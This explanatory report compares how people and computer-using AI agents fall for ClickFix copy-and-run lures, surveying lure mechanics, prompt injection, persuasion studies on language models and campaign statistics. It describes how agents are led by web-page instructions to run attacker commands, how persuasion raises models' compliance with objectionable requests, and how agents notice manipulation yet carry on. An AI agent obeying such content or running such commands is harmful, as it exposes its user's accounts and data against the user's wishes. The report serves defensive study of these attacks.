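# Do computer-using AI agents fall for the copy-and-run scams that fool people?

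## How copy-and-run lures work and how agents operate a computer

A copy-and-run lure is a message or web page that persuades its target to copy a command and run it on their own machine. The command downloads malicious software, so the target installs it for the attacker. Most of these lures are called ClickFix, a name that covers those posing as a check that the user is human, an error fix or an update. Microsoft first observed the technique in early 2024 and now sees campaigns aimed at thousands of devices every day. It is a form of social engineering, in which an attacker deceives a target into doing something harmful instead of exploiting a software flaw.

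These campaigns have targeted people. Companies now also offer computer-using agents, AI systems that read a screen or page and then click, type and run commands to finish a user's task. An agent that compares prices or fills in a form can land on the same pages as its user. The outcome depends partly on how the lure works and partly on what the agent's developer has allowed it to do.

### The stages of a lure

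MITRE ATT&CK's *User Execution* (2025) describes these lures in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques that security teams use as a common reference. The catalogue lists "Malicious Copy and Paste" under user execution, the family of techniques in which the victim starts the harmful code, and gives Windows, macOS and Linux as the affected systems. The entry also covers a related trick in which victims paste a login code and so complete a sign-in that the attacker began. This is not strictly a copy-and-run lure, because no command runs on the victim's machine.

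Microsoft describes three main routes to a scam page: a phishing email, a malicious advertisement, and a legitimate website that attackers have broken into. Emails in one June 2025 campaign impersonated the US Social Security Administration and led to a close copy of its website. In the advertising route, people who pressed play on free film sites got a scam page in a new tab. On a compromised site, the attacker hardly needs bait because the visitor chose to go there. The real page appears briefly, and then a fake human check replaces it. Sophos' *ClickFix campaign abuses Deno runtime for infostealer delivery* documents the same pattern in June 2026, with fake checks on compromised WordPress sites that imitate those of the web-security firm Cloudflare.

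The target then sees an apparent problem to solve. Early pages imitated a browser crash or a missing Word extension, while more recent ones copy the human checks, or CAPTCHAs, that Google and Cloudflare supply to real sites. NCSC's *Week 8* (2026), from the Swiss government's cyber security centre, also lists failed browser updates and connection errors but names the CAPTCHA as the most common pretext. People complete these checks often and rarely think about them. Microsoft explains that the technique relies on such habits, because targets tend to fix minor technical problems themselves when a page offers them a way.

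Next, the command reaches the clipboard, often before the target has read it. W3C's *Clipboard API and events*, the specification for how browsers handle copying and pasting, lets a website write to the system clipboard, which other programs on the machine share. The specification limits the kinds of data that an untrusted page may place there, since some data could trigger a flaw in local software. These limits don't stop a command, which is plain text and doesn't need such a flaw. In the pages that Microsoft analysed, clicking the fake check copied the command. The Swiss centre describes pages that copy it as soon as they open, and Recorded Future (2026) reports lures in which the victim copies it by hand.

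Finally, the page displays steps that look like the rest of the check and tell the target to open a system tool that accepts commands, paste the text and confirm it. On Windows, early lures sent people to the command-line programs Terminal and PowerShell. Microsoft suspects that a built-in warning there put some people off, and that operators moved to the Run box, a small launcher, because few ordinary users know what it is for. On a Mac the tool is Terminal, where Apple has added an alert. According to Apple's *If your Mac blocks a Terminal command paste or script*, the alert appears when someone who does not regularly use Terminal pastes a command from a source such as a website, a chat agent or an email. The user can still go ahead unless macOS recognises known malware and blocks the paste.

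Once the target runs the command, the attacker usually needs nothing more from them. The command downloads malware, in most cases an infostealer, which collects saved passwords, the contents of cryptocurrency wallets and session cookies. The cookies let an attacker into an account without its password, and in a company that access can be the first step towards a ransomware attack.

### Why the attacker needs the target's hands

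A copy-and-run lure needs its target to run the command because a web page cannot start programs by itself, at least in a browser that works as intended. The design documents of Chromium, the open-source project that underlies Google Chrome, describe a privileged process, called the broker, and sandboxed processes that run the code in web pages. Sandboxed code cannot make lasting changes to the computer or read confidential information on it. When it needs something from the operating system, the broker checks the request against a policy and either carries it out or refuses. The documents note one important exception, which is that a bug in the operating system can let code bypass these restrictions.

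A copy-and-run lure relies on the person at the keyboard to carry text out of the browser on the clipboard and run it as a command. The command then runs with that person's permissions.

Those permissions also help attackers get past the second obstacle, security software. Antivirus programs often block a direct download of malware, but the NCSC bulletin explains that in these attacks the user runs the download command, so many security tools raise no alarm. MITRE ATT&CK makes a similar point about email filters and browser sandboxes, which exist largely to keep harmful files out. Microsoft also found that the final malware often runs only in memory, where legitimate Windows programs load it, so there may be no conventional file to detect.

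Defenders can still detect the attack. A victim who pastes a malicious command may at first leave traces similar to those of an administrator who pastes a setup command, but the events around the command can reveal the difference. MITRE advises defenders to look for three events within a short period: activity in a browser or email program, then a command tool starting with suspicious content, then a connection to an outside address. Such detection has gaps. In early 2025, Microsoft counted thousands of devices a month on which a user had run a ClickFix command even though detection software was active.

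In a copy-and-run scam, the person only has to read the page, copy text from the browser into a system tool, and confirm. Some computer-using agents can do all of this.

### How an agent operates a computer

An agent works in a loop, which *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) divides into five steps. First, the agent captures the state of the screen or page. Second, it combines this with the user's instructions and its memory of earlier steps. Third, the model reasons about what to do. Fourth, the agent issues an action, such as a click. Fifth, it observes the effect, which begins the next round.

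According to Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the developer documentation for the Claude models, the model requests actions and the developer's application carries them out. If a user asks for a picture of a cat on the desktop, Claude might reply with a request to click at a certain point on the screen. The application performs the click and sends back the result, often as a new screenshot. Claude can request 17 kinds of action, including typing and pressing keys, and can put several in one reply. Anthropic calls the repetition of these steps without user input the "agent loop". The loop ends when the model answers with text instead of requesting another action, or when the application reaches a limit on the number of rounds. Unless the developer has built in a check, nobody needs to look at the screen while the loop runs.

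Agents differ in what they observe. OpenAI's developer guide describes one set of tools for taking screenshots and another for reading a page's text and controls. A screenshot shows the agent roughly what a person would see, while the page's text or code may include material that a person wouldn't see. Neither shows the clipboard's contents, so an agent that has just clicked a fake verification check may know no more than a human visitor about what it has copied.

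Agents also differ in how they act. OpenAI recommends that its GPT-6 Astra model operate the browser or desktop by writing short programs instead of clicking one step at a time. A single program can combine many actions, which speeds up ordinary work but means that several steps may pass before the model looks at the screen again.

How vulnerable an agent is to copy-and-run lures depends mostly on whether it can act outside the browser. A browser agent is a computer-using agent that can act only inside one. An example was the agent mode in Atlas, a browser that OpenAI wound down in August 2026. According to OpenAI, the agent could not run code in the browser, download files, install extensions, or access other applications or the file system. Such an agent might believe a lure and click through the fake check, but it would have nowhere to run the command.

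Agents with a full desktop or a terminal have no such barrier. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude typically works with a command-line tool alongside its control of the mouse and keyboard. The documentation points developers to a separate browser tool for tasks that stay inside web pages. Developers choose which of these tools to switch on, so the same model can be a browser agent in one product and a desktop agent in another. Readers therefore can't tell from the model's name alone whether a lure could do damage through it.

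The harm a malicious command can do depends partly on whose computer it runs on. ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's successor to its browser-based Operator, can run code, but on its own virtual computer. Anthropic's sample set-up likewise keeps the desktop inside an isolated container. A command run there would not directly reach the files on the user's laptop, but it could reach whatever the user had brought into the virtual machine, such as documents or logged-in accounts. Anthropic therefore advises developers to keep sensitive data away from the agent and warns that logging in increases the risk.

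### Social engineering and prompt injection

An AI system that reads web pages is exposed to a second kind of attack, prompt injection, in which the system treats text it reads as an instruction, against its user's wishes. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a language model to score job applications. One candidate hides a line in their CV that tells the model to approve it, and the model does. David C traces the problem to the way these models work. A database can keep commands strictly separate from stored data, but a language model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one run of text and predicts what comes next. Developers can train it to give the request priority, but nothing inside the model enforces a boundary between the two.

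Human readers don't see the hidden line in the CV, so it doesn't deceive them. Fortune (2025) describes the same risk for browser agents, from web pages that contain commands invisible to people. The instructions in a copy-and-run lure, by contrast, are visible and written for people.

A visible instruction can be both social engineering and prompt injection. As a harmless example, suppose a user asks an agent for a library's opening hours, and the library's page says in ordinary type that visitors must join the mailing list before they can see the hours. The notice is false, and the hours are one click away. A person who signs up has fallen for a small piece of social engineering. An agent that signs up has too, but it has also let text on a page direct it to do something its user never asked for and would not have wanted. That fits the definition of prompt injection, even though the notice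 was neither hidden nor addressed to a machine.

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* calls prompt injection a type of social engineering specific to conversational AI. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) adds that the most effective real attacks increasingly rely on a plausible story. Its example is a 2025 email that read like routine follow-up to a work meeting and falsely claimed the assistant had authority to pass on an employee's details. The attack worked in half of the test runs. A filter that looks for suspicious phrases will struggle with such a message because it would have to recognise a lie, often without the necessary context.

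The Decoder, a technology news site, calls the comparison misleading, and David C's account offers one reason for caution. A person fooled by a web page can still know that the page is not their employer, but a language model has no equally firm way to tell whose words it is reading. The dispute matters for defence because learning to spot false claims may help an agent resist deception but do little to stop it obeying instructions from the wrong source. When an agent runs the command in a copy-and-run lure, it is hard to tell from the outside whether it believed the page or simply followed it.

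### Three conditions for harm

A copy-and-run lure can harm an agent's user only if the agent encounters the lure, can reach a place to run commands, and complies. OpenAI uses a similar scheme from security engineering, in which an attacker needs a "source", some way to influence the system, and a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here the fake check is the source, the command line is the sink, and the agent connects them by complying.

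In terms of probability, the risk on a given task is a product:

P(harm) = P(meets the lure) × P(can run commands, given that it meets the lure) × P(complies, given both)

If any factor is zero, the risk is zero. An easily fooled agent that has no way to reach a command line is safe from this attack, though not from others. A desktop agent that rarely complies may still be a concern if it visits many pages unsupervised. The formula doesn't include the severity of the harm, which depends on the data and accounts the command can access.

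People and agents differ mainly in whether they can open a system tool to run the command. People at their own computers nearly always can, unless an employer has disabled the tool, as Microsoft suggests for staff who do not need the Run box. Figures on human victims therefore mostly reflect how many people meet a lure and how many go along with it. A test that shows a lure to an agent with a working terminal ensures that the agent meets the lure and can run the command. Its attack success rate, the share of runs in which the agent carries out the harmful action, therefore estimates only how often the agent goes along with the lure.

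## Three views of why agents fall for these lures

Security companies, academics and AI developers offer three main explanations for why agents run the commands in copy-and-run lures. The first is that agents inherit the human weakness for scams from the human text they learn from. The second is that language models cannot reliably separate instructions from the content they read, which is a weakness of their own that only looks like gullibility. The third, which OpenAI's writing supports, is that susceptibility depends on training and product design and so could fall below the human level. Several writers accept parts of more than one explanation.

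### Inherited human weaknesses

*Scamlexity*, the security company Guardio's report on its tests of AI browsers, makes this argument most bluntly. Guardio says that AI browsers share the blind spots that scams exploit in people but lack people's instinctive scepticism. Its main evidence is that old scams, such as a fake shop, worked on an AI browser with almost no adaptation. Guardio adds that developers design these systems to put pleasing their users above almost everything else, so an agent will tend to finish a job without checking whether it is safe.

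Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) offer a fuller explanation in *When Bots Take the Bait*. They use the name AgentBait for web pages designed to persuade an agent to take a risky action. These pages succeeded in 67.5% of their test runs. Their types of inducement, the persuasive part of a lure, draw on psychologist Robert Cialdini's work on how people influence one another.

Part of their explanation is trust in authority. Models learn from text in which encyclopaedias, official documents and mainstream news carry great weight, so they tend to treat official-looking claims as reliable. Agents also rely heavily on what has already happened in a task, so a request that looks like the next step in a form can pass as part of the task. The software frameworks that run these agents also put too much emphasis on completing the task.

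Suppose a user sends an agent to fetch a document from a website, and the site shows a fake human check. The agent might comply because the check carries a familiar company's name, looks like a step that often comes before a page loads, and blocks access to the document. A hurried person might comply for much the same reasons.

But in the same paper's survey of earlier research, Wu and colleagues write that web agents, unlike humans, "lack psychological weaknesses" and have structural flaws instead. Both statements can be true if agents respond to the same cues as people but through a different internal process. In that case, "inherit" describes only the behaviour, and defenders can't assume that what protects people will also protect agents.

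### Experiments with classic persuasion

The best experimental support for an inherited weakness comes from tests on chatbots. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven principles of persuasion that work on people also work on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Cialdini, who popularised the principles, was a co-author. The team asked the model to insult the user and to explain how to make a regulated drug, two requests it often refused.

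For each principle, they wrote one prompt that used it and a control prompt, similar in length and tone, that omitted or neutralised it. In the authority test, for instance, the request's supposed endorsement came from a famous AI developer in one prompt and from an unknown person in the control. They ran 1,000 conversations for every combination of request, principle and prompt type, 28,000 in all. A language model judged whether each reply complied. Compliance averaged 33.3% with the control prompts and 72.0% with the persuasive ones.

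The effect also appeared in other models. In a pilot with the larger GPT-4o, persuasion raised compliance in only about half of the cases, because in the rest the model nearly always complied or nearly always refused. *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) then reported a stricter test of Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, all set to reason before they answered. Every request concerned one of six regulated substances. Across 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. The effect was smaller than in 2025, but it was positive for every principle on every model, and statistically significant in 19 of the 21 combinations.

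| Principle | Tendency in people | 2025 compliance, control to persuasive | 2026 compliance, control to persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Deferring to experts and officials | 18% to 84% | 25% to 35% |
| Commitment | Staying consistent with an earlier step | 10% to 100% | 47% to 83% |
| Liking | Helping those who praise us | 64% to 75% | 19% to 26% |
| Reciprocity | Returning favours | 49% to 57% | 24% to 31% |
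| Scarcity | Valuing what may soon run out | 31% to 81% | 54% to 63% |
| Social proof | Doing what others do | 46% to 57% | 57% to 76% |
| Unity | Favouring one's own group | 16% to 50% | 23% to 45% |

Meincke and colleagues warn against reading such figures as a ranking of the principles, since the results depended on how they worded each prompt. In the 2025 controls, when asked for the same insult, GPT-4o mini complied with 2.1% of the prompts for unity and 90.4% of those for social proof. The researchers had omitted or neutralised the principle in both, so other details of the prompts must have changed the model's behaviour by far more than persuasion did on average. Social cues clearly influence a language model, but so do other details of a prompt, possibly including some that a person would ignore.

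The large effect of commitment has more than one possible cause. In the 2026 test, the model first answered an easier, related question in the persuasive version, while in the control it was asked the harder question straight away. A person who has said yes once may want to stay consistent, but a language model might simply continue the pattern of a conversation in which it has just given a full answer.

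Boots (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web*, ran a simulation that helps to separate these possibilities. One agent agreed to help a second agent with a limited task, and the second agent later asked for something the user had not authorised. Boots ran two versions with the same agreement and request, but in one the second agent also cited the agreement as a reason to comply. This appeal raised the rate at which the first agent tried to take the unauthorised step from 43.3% to 96.7%. The appeal itself therefore had an effect, at least on Qwen3-4B, the one small model Boots tested. Boots does not assume that the agent felt anything like duty.

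More reasoning does not reliably protect agents. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) found that a setting with more reasoning made agents that operate graphical interfaces about 70% more susceptible to a social-influence nudge. A nudge is a design that steers a choice without forbidding any option. Reasoning changed which kind of influence worked best on the agents, but they remained biased.

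Meincke and colleagues say they don't know exactly why persuasion works on language models. They think the most plausible explanation is that models learn the pattern from human text, in which people defer to experts and return favours, and that human raters then strengthen it by rewarding polite, cooperative answers. Models would then inherit the tendency from people without needing to feel fear, loyalty or embarrassment.

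The experiments also differ from a copy-and-run lure because the persuasion came from the user, whose requests a model normally follows. In a lure it comes from a web page, so an agent that gives in has also followed instructions from the wrong party.

### Confusion between instructions and content

Some security researchers think the main problem is that agents take orders from the wrong party, a problem older than AI. Telephone networks once carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a caller who whistled the right tone could control the equipment. *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), a post on the security technologist Bruce Schneier's blog, recounts how AT&T ended this by moving the signals to a separate channel. Schneier considers prompt injection the same kind of flaw.

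A language model has no separate channel for instructions, so David C compares it to a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. In a copy-and-run lure, the privilege is the agent's access to a terminal. Engineers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable" and that developers can therefore only reduce the likelihood and impact of attacks.

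In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) looked for this confusion inside the models. Developers label the text a model receives to show whether it comes from, say, the user or an outside source. Ye and colleagues placed identical passages under different labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. They then gave four models real user messages under the label for outside material. The classifier still gave an average probability of 76% to 88%, depending on the model, that the text was the user's, which shows that the models' internal activity reflected how the text sounded more than how it was labeled.

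This confusion also predicted whether attacks succeeded. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the measured confusion was lowest and 70% when it was highest. The four models were mid-sized, so the largest models may behave differently.

Embrace The Red's *AI ClickFix*, a security researcher's 2025 account of trying such lures on an agent, attributes their success to the same kind of failure, in which agents may follow on-screen instructions from untrusted content. If so, the lure doesn't have to deceive the agent. The steps alone might be enough, without the familiar logo and fake check that help persuade a person.

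However, Ye and colleagues mostly studied text that passed for the user's own words or the model's own reasoning, whereas a copy-and-run lure reads like the directions websites give visitors. So their measurements don't establish whether a model would treat such directions as a request from its user.

People also have defences that models lack. In *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks* (Schneier on Security), Schneier and Barath Raghavan imagine a drive-through customer who orders a burger and tells the worker to hand over the cash in the drawer. The worker refuses because they know what the job involves and what a customer may ask for. People also tend to stop and reconsider when something feels wrong, which Schneier and Raghavan call an interruption reflex. They argue that language models lack this reflex and reduce all this context to similarities between pieces of text. They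 conclude that current models are "far more gullible than people", though they acknowledge that con artists often defeat human defences too.

A direct comparison supports the idea that people and agents fail differently. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave people and an agent the same tasks on pages with dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer users into choices they did not intend. People fell for them because they took mental shortcuts and complied out of habit, whereas the agent fell for them because of blind spots in its procedure. Perception may explain part of the difference. People notice colour, contrast and layout, while an agent that reads a page's code tends to process elements in the order they appear there.

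Agents and people may still fall for these lures for some of the same reasons. Tang and colleagues also found that agents sometimes noticed a manipulative design but put the task first anyway. Wu and colleagues attribute agents' failures to this same focus on the task, which a person in a hurry may share.

### Training and product design

A flaw common to all language models can't by itself explain why some resist deception far better than others. *SEA* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models by putting them in charge of a simulated user's apps and accounts. Another language model played a scammer who posed as a trusted contact and tried, over many messages, to obtain money or sensitive information. On the Chinese-language tasks, the scammer succeeded in 16.9% of cases against GPT-6 and 84.3% against Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model.

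Additional training on simulated scams lowered Qwen3-8B's rate to 38.8%, and a safety instruction lowered GPT-5.4's from 18.1% to 0.6%. These scams unfold in conversation and don't ask the agent to paste a command, so the rates can't be used as estimates for copy-and-run lures. But they show that developers can greatly change a model's susceptibility without building a new kind of model.

OpenAI reports seeing a similar trend. Early models often obeyed instructions planted on web pages because their training hadn't prepared them for hostile content. It says that as models became smarter, they became less vulnerable to these simple attacks, and attackers responded by adding social engineering.

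OpenAI's approach to defence draws on customer service. An employer expects some customers to mislead its staff, so it limits the refunds employees can give and flags suspicious emails. OpenAI advises developers to ask what controls a human employee would have in the agent's position, and to build those. It also expects "a maximally intelligent AI model" to resist social engineering better than a human agent, but says this will not always be feasible or cost-effective.

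OpenAI says it wants agents to be as safe to work with as a trustworthy, security-savvy colleague. It trains models to distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted ones, uses automated attacks to find weaknesses, and runs separate monitors that it can update quickly. It also hopes to discover new attacks internally before criminals use them. But Fortune quotes the company as conceding that prompt injection, like scams, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". Agents could still become harder to fool than people, who also continue to fall for scams.

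Ye and colleagues argue that current training mostly leads models to memorise known attacks. This would explain why some models score almost perfectly on benchmarks but fail against human attackers who keep adapting.

Results from He and colleagues give some support to this doubt. When the simulated scammer also issued direct commands to the agent, its success rate rose from 0.6% to 45.0% against GPT-5.4 with the safety instruction, but fell from 35.0% to 15.6% against Claude Opus 4.6. He and colleagues suggest that resisting social engineering and resisting injected instructions are separate abilities. If they are right, a developer could strengthen one and leave the other weak, and a copy-and-run lure may exploit a weakness in either.

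### Where the views part

The first disagreement is over which features of a lure that work on people also work on agents. If agents inherit human weaknesses, trusted names and urgency should work on both people and agents, and a lure without them should be much less effective. If agents confuse instructions with content, clear steps should matter more than a convincing story, and text invisible to people could work as well as visible text. If training matters most, the features that work should differ between models, and the most dangerous lures should be those that a developer did not anticipate.

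Sources also disagree about whether agents or people fall for lures more often. Guardio expects agents to do worse because they lack human scepticism, and Schneier and Raghavan agree that today's models are more gullible than people. OpenAI expects a sufficiently capable model to do better than a person. Settling this for a given lure requires a human baseline, which is how people do on the same test. The persuasion experiments don't provide one, because Meincke and colleagues tested only models.

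It is also unclear whether an agent that recognises a lure will refuse it. Better recognition should help an agent that believes false claims, but one that simply follows instructions could describe a page as suspicious and still follow the instructions on it. There are hints of this in the agents that noticed dark patterns and carried on, and in the 2026 persuasion tests, where some models remarked on the user's flattery in their reasoning. Meincke and colleagues compare this to people, who become harder to persuade once they notice the tactic, but noticing did not make the models consistently resistant.

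Guardio wants AI browsers to have the protections that people already use, such as phishing detection, site reputation checks and malware scans. David C puts more weight on limits outside the model, because a model that cannot reliably tell instructions from content may also misread a warning. OpenAI combines training with such limits. All three would restrict what a deceived agent can do, but they differ mainly on how far to rely on teaching the agent to spot the lure.

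## What documented campaigns show about people

Since 2024, security companies have documented copy-and-run lures aimed at people. Their reports describe the pages and the malware in detail but contain much less about how people respond. Investigators can collect the attackers' pages and examine infected machines, but rarely see visitors who closed the tab.

### From document errors to human checks

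Microsoft first saw the technique between March and June 2024, in emails from a group it tracks as Storm-1607. In one campaign that May, the group sent tens of thousands of emails about payments and invoices to organisations in the US and Canada. Each had an attachment that opened as a web page, showing a picture of a Word document behind an error message and a button for instructions on fixing the error. The supposed fix was to copy and run commands that tried to install DarkGate, which can record keystrokes and download other malware.

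Attackers then moved the lure from attachments to websites and replaced fake error messages with fake human checks. In March 2025, thousands of emails that seemed to come from a web-hosting company sent people in Germany to a page that asked them to prove they were human. The same month, a group that had traditionally used email began breaking into legitimate websites and placing fake checks on them. Microsoft's annual *Digital Defense Report* (2025) dates the rapid surge in ClickFix to November 2024.

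Advertising brought far more visitors. In April 2025, malicious adverts on free film sites could send tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands, to scam pages in a single day. Only one of those pages was a ClickFix lure. By March 2026, Recorded Future was tracking five separate clusters of ClickFix activity. They differed in theme and infrastructure, but all used fake checks that the visitor was human. Recorded Future concluded that the method had become a standard template for many unconnected groups.

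Attackers also adapted the lures to target Mac users and people looking for AI tools. The security blog SecDef described Google adverts in 2026 that led to fake documentation for AI coding tools, including Claude Code and Gemini CLI. Mac users who followed the installation steps installed the infostealer Atomic Stealer. In November 2026, The Hacker News reported that the security company Island had found 186 web addresses imitating AI tools. Some led to ClickFix-style lures, and others to browser-hijacking malware or extensions that redirected people's searches.

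The consequences of a single pasted command have grown too. *TerminalFix campaign deploys a reverse tunnel through multistage intrusion* (Patil, Natarajan and Raghavan, August 2026) describes a campaign that began with a fake CAPTCHA and ended with a reverse tunnel, a connection opened from inside the victim's network that lets an attacker back in. The Hacker News' *ROMULUS ClickFix Attacks Deliver RAT That Can Spy on Users* (2026) covers a November campaign whose malware gave attackers remote control of the computer and access to its files. Red Code's *How Attackers Are Adapting ClickFix Into Longer Attack Chains* (2026) reports that attackers increasingly use the first command to get into a whole network. In one of its cases, a person searched Bing for the legal research service Westlaw, clicked a sponsored result and landed on a fake Westlaw page with ClickFix instructions.

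One of the latest campaigns involves an AI agent, but the lure still targets a person. *ClickFix campaign targets crypto users with AI coding agent* (Patil and Robielos, 2026) describes an attack on cryptocurrency users that installs a malicious browser extension and misuses a legitimate AI coding agent to steal data.

### The Lampion campaign, from email to outcome

Microsoft traced every stage of a campaign it first identified in May 2025, when the attackers were targeting Portuguese organisations in government, finance and transport. They were trying to install Lampion, an infostealer that looks for banking information.

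Targets received an email with a compressed file attached. The file contained a web page that, when opened, redirected them to a fake Portuguese tax authority site that displayed the lure. Those who followed the instructions ran a command that downloaded a small script. This script installed a second script and scheduled it to run later, and the second downloaded a third, much larger one.

The third script checked for antivirus software and for signs of a sandbox, an isolated machine that researchers use to study malware. It sent details of the computer to the attackers' server and scheduled a restart. After the restart, another program was supposed to fetch Lampion.

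But the code that Microsoft investigated never downloaded Lampion, because the instruction to do so had been switched off. The attack stopped one step before the theft, though the attackers had already collected information about the computer and set a program to run when the computer started. The campaign was still active in June 2025, and by then Microsoft had also seen it in Switzerland, Luxembourg, France, Hungary and Mexico.

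The person in this case complied fully but lost no banking data to Lampion. A count of people who ran the command would include them, but a count of Lampion infections would not. Many published figures on ClickFix don't make clear which stage they measure.

### Why investigators think people comply

Investigators have suggested several human tendencies that these lures exploit, mostly inferring them from the lures' design. Microsoft's explanation centres on the wish to fix small problems. ErrTraffic, a kit that criminals can buy to run such campaigns, takes this idea furthest. It replaces a hacked website's text with meaningless symbols, tilts the layout and makes the page shake when the mouse moves. Only the fake update form stays readable, according to Censys' *ErrTraffic*, an analysis of the kit's source code. Hudson Rock's *The Industrialization of “ClickFix”* (2025), from a company that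 tracks stolen passwords, says the effect is meant to cause panic and urgency.

Investigators attribute people's lack of alarm at fake human checks to habit. *"Prove you're human" just became the attack* (2026), from UT Austin's security centre, calls the human check a ritual that almost nobody questions. *User Perception of CAPTCHAs* (2024), a survey of university and internet users, provides some background evidence for this. It found that people dislike these checks but accept them as a necessary burden, and that people who failed a check at the first attempt often left the site. A lure that adds several unfamiliar steps might therefore also lose some visitors, though the survey didn't test this.

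Trust in familiar names is another common explanation. According to Beauceron Security's *Beauceron Launches Industry-First ClickFix Phishing Simulations*, people lower their guard because the scams resemble trusted brands such as Cloudflare. Some attackers also exploit existing relationships. In the campaign described in *Fake PharmaCare PDF sent from genuine provider accounts delivers remote-access malware*, companies received the link from their own benefits provider's email address.

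Even a careful person can be misled by these scams. Security training often tells people to hover over a link to see where it leads. In the campaign that impersonated the US Social Security Administration, the button in the email pointed to a Google advertising address that redirected to the fake site. Microsoft says this undermined the advice. The email also included real links to the agency's social media accounts.

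Microsoft also points to people's unfamiliarity with the Windows Run box, and an office worker may comply because they can't tell how strange the request is. That explanation fits the fake documentation for AI coding tools less well, because developers use a terminal every day and often install software by pasting a command from a website. They may comply because the request is so ordinary.

The design of a lure is reasonable evidence of what its operator thinks will work. Operators also have a financial reason to drop lures that fail, so the continued use of the fake human check suggests that it succeeds often enough to be profitable. But it could also have spread because it suits any website and comes ready-made in kits. Campaign reports also can't be used to separate the tendencies, because a single fake check may combine a trusted brand, a routine task and an unfamiliar tool. Measuring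 how much each matters would require an experiment that changed one at a time.

### What the popular figures count

The most widely quoted figure, from the 2025 edition of Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report*, is that ClickFix accounts for 47% of attacks. The report covers July 2024 to June 2025, and the figure includes only attacks in notifications from Defender Experts, a Microsoft service whose analysts alert customers to threats. Phishing came second with 35%, followed by password spraying (trying likely passwords on many accounts) with 10%.

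About 47 of every 100 attacks in these notifications began with ClickFix. That share doesn't measure how many people saw a lure and ignored it. The 47 attacks could have come from 60 people who saw a lure or from 60,000, and the compliance rate would be a thousand times higher in the first case.

Even as a measure of how attackers get in, the 47% depends on which cases Microsoft counted. In the same edition, social engineering accounted for 10% and phishing for 6% of the cases handled by the company's incident response team, which investigates breaches. In another 20%, the team could not determine how the attackers got in. The two teams see different attacks and sort them differently, so neither set of figures describes all attacks.

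Others have also repeated the 47% figure less precisely. The Hacker News' *17,000 URLs Reveal How ClickFix Turns Trusted Websites Into Malware Traps* (2026) dates it to 2025, although half of the period it covers fell in 2024. Microsoft (2026) has since published a new edition covering July 2025 to June 2026, so the 47% is from an earlier year.

Growth figures have similar problems. *ClickFix Attacks*, published by Arsen, which sells security training, says that ClickFix attacks rose by 517% "in 2025 alone" and credits data from the antivirus company ESET. ScamSandbox's *Fake CAPTCHA Scam (2026)* gives the same percentage for the first half of 2025. Over either period, that is about a sixfold increase. ESET's data record what its products detect, so the count can rise because attackers send out more lures or because the products get better at spotting them, even if people are no more likely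 to comply.

Other companies' counts measure different things. Netskope's *ClickFix* ranks the technique first worldwide among the threats Netskope tracks, but also shows a 31% fall from the previous period. Vega's *ClickFix in Q2 2026* (2026) reports ClickFix activity in more than half of its customers' environments that quarter. One careless employee could be enough for a company to count towards that share.

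Microsoft's figures for targeted devices and advert traffic don't give a compliance rate, because neither counts the people who complied. The company reports that campaigns target thousands of devices every day, but it counts a device whether or not anyone ran a command on it. Its estimate of daily traffic from the film-site adverts covers only one campaign and includes visitors whom the adverts sent to other kinds of scam.

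### The ErrTraffic conversion rate

One published figure looks like a compliance rate. In December 2025, Hudson Rock reported that some campaigns using ErrTraffic, a kit offered for $800 on Russian-language crime forums, infected nearly 60% of the visitors who interacted with the lure. The kit's dashboard shows its operator a conversion rate, the share of people shown a lure who take the step the operator counts as success.

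The 60% comes from a dashboard that recorded 34 views and 20 "downloads", which gives 58.8%. Hudson Rock itself describes the traffic as low and "likely a test campaign". With so few views, chance alone could have moved the result a long way. A standard way to express this is the Wilson 95% interval, where p is the observed share, n is the number of views and z is 1.96:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

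With 20 clicks in 34 views, the interval for the true click rate runs from about 42% to 74%. This assumes that the views came from independent visitors who were typical of the people an attack would reach. If the seller produced some of the views while testing the kit, we can't use the interval to estimate how often real victims click.

There are other reasons to distrust the dashboard. It shows 69% of traffic coming from Windows and 36% from Android, which adds up to more than 100%. Its view count may also leave out some visitors, because the kit's script stops when it detects an automated browser or a visitor from a blocked country, according to Censys.

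More importantly, Hudson Rock explains that the 20 "downloads" are people who clicked the fix button. In a copy-and-run lure, that click only copies the command. The person must still run it, and the malware must then get past any security software:

P(infected | view) = P(clicks | view) × P(runs the command | clicks) × P(malware works | command runs)

The dashboard estimates only the first factor. If, for illustration, half of those who clicked ran the command and the malware worked on half of those people's machines, the infection rate would be about 15%, a quarter of the reported figure.

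These visitors also may not have seen a copy-and-run lure at all. The dashboard belonged to version 2 of the kit. Hudson Rock says version 2 gives victims a command to paste, but Censys says only version 3 does. According to Censys, version 2 shows fake prompts to update the browser or install a missing font, both of which download a file. Censys' account rests on stronger evidence because it obtained the source code. If Censys is right, the 58.8% measures how many people clicked to download a fake update, which is a more familiar and much shorter task than running a command.

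The kit's database records page views, clicks and whether the malware was delivered, so an operator with real traffic could get a much better estimate of how often people fall for the scam than any published so far. Censys found only five servers running the kit.

### No measured rate for people

No controlled study appears to have measured how often people comply with a copy-and-run lure, so there is no human baseline for this scam. Such a study would show the lure to a known number of people, with a harmless command in place of the malicious one, and record how many reached each step.

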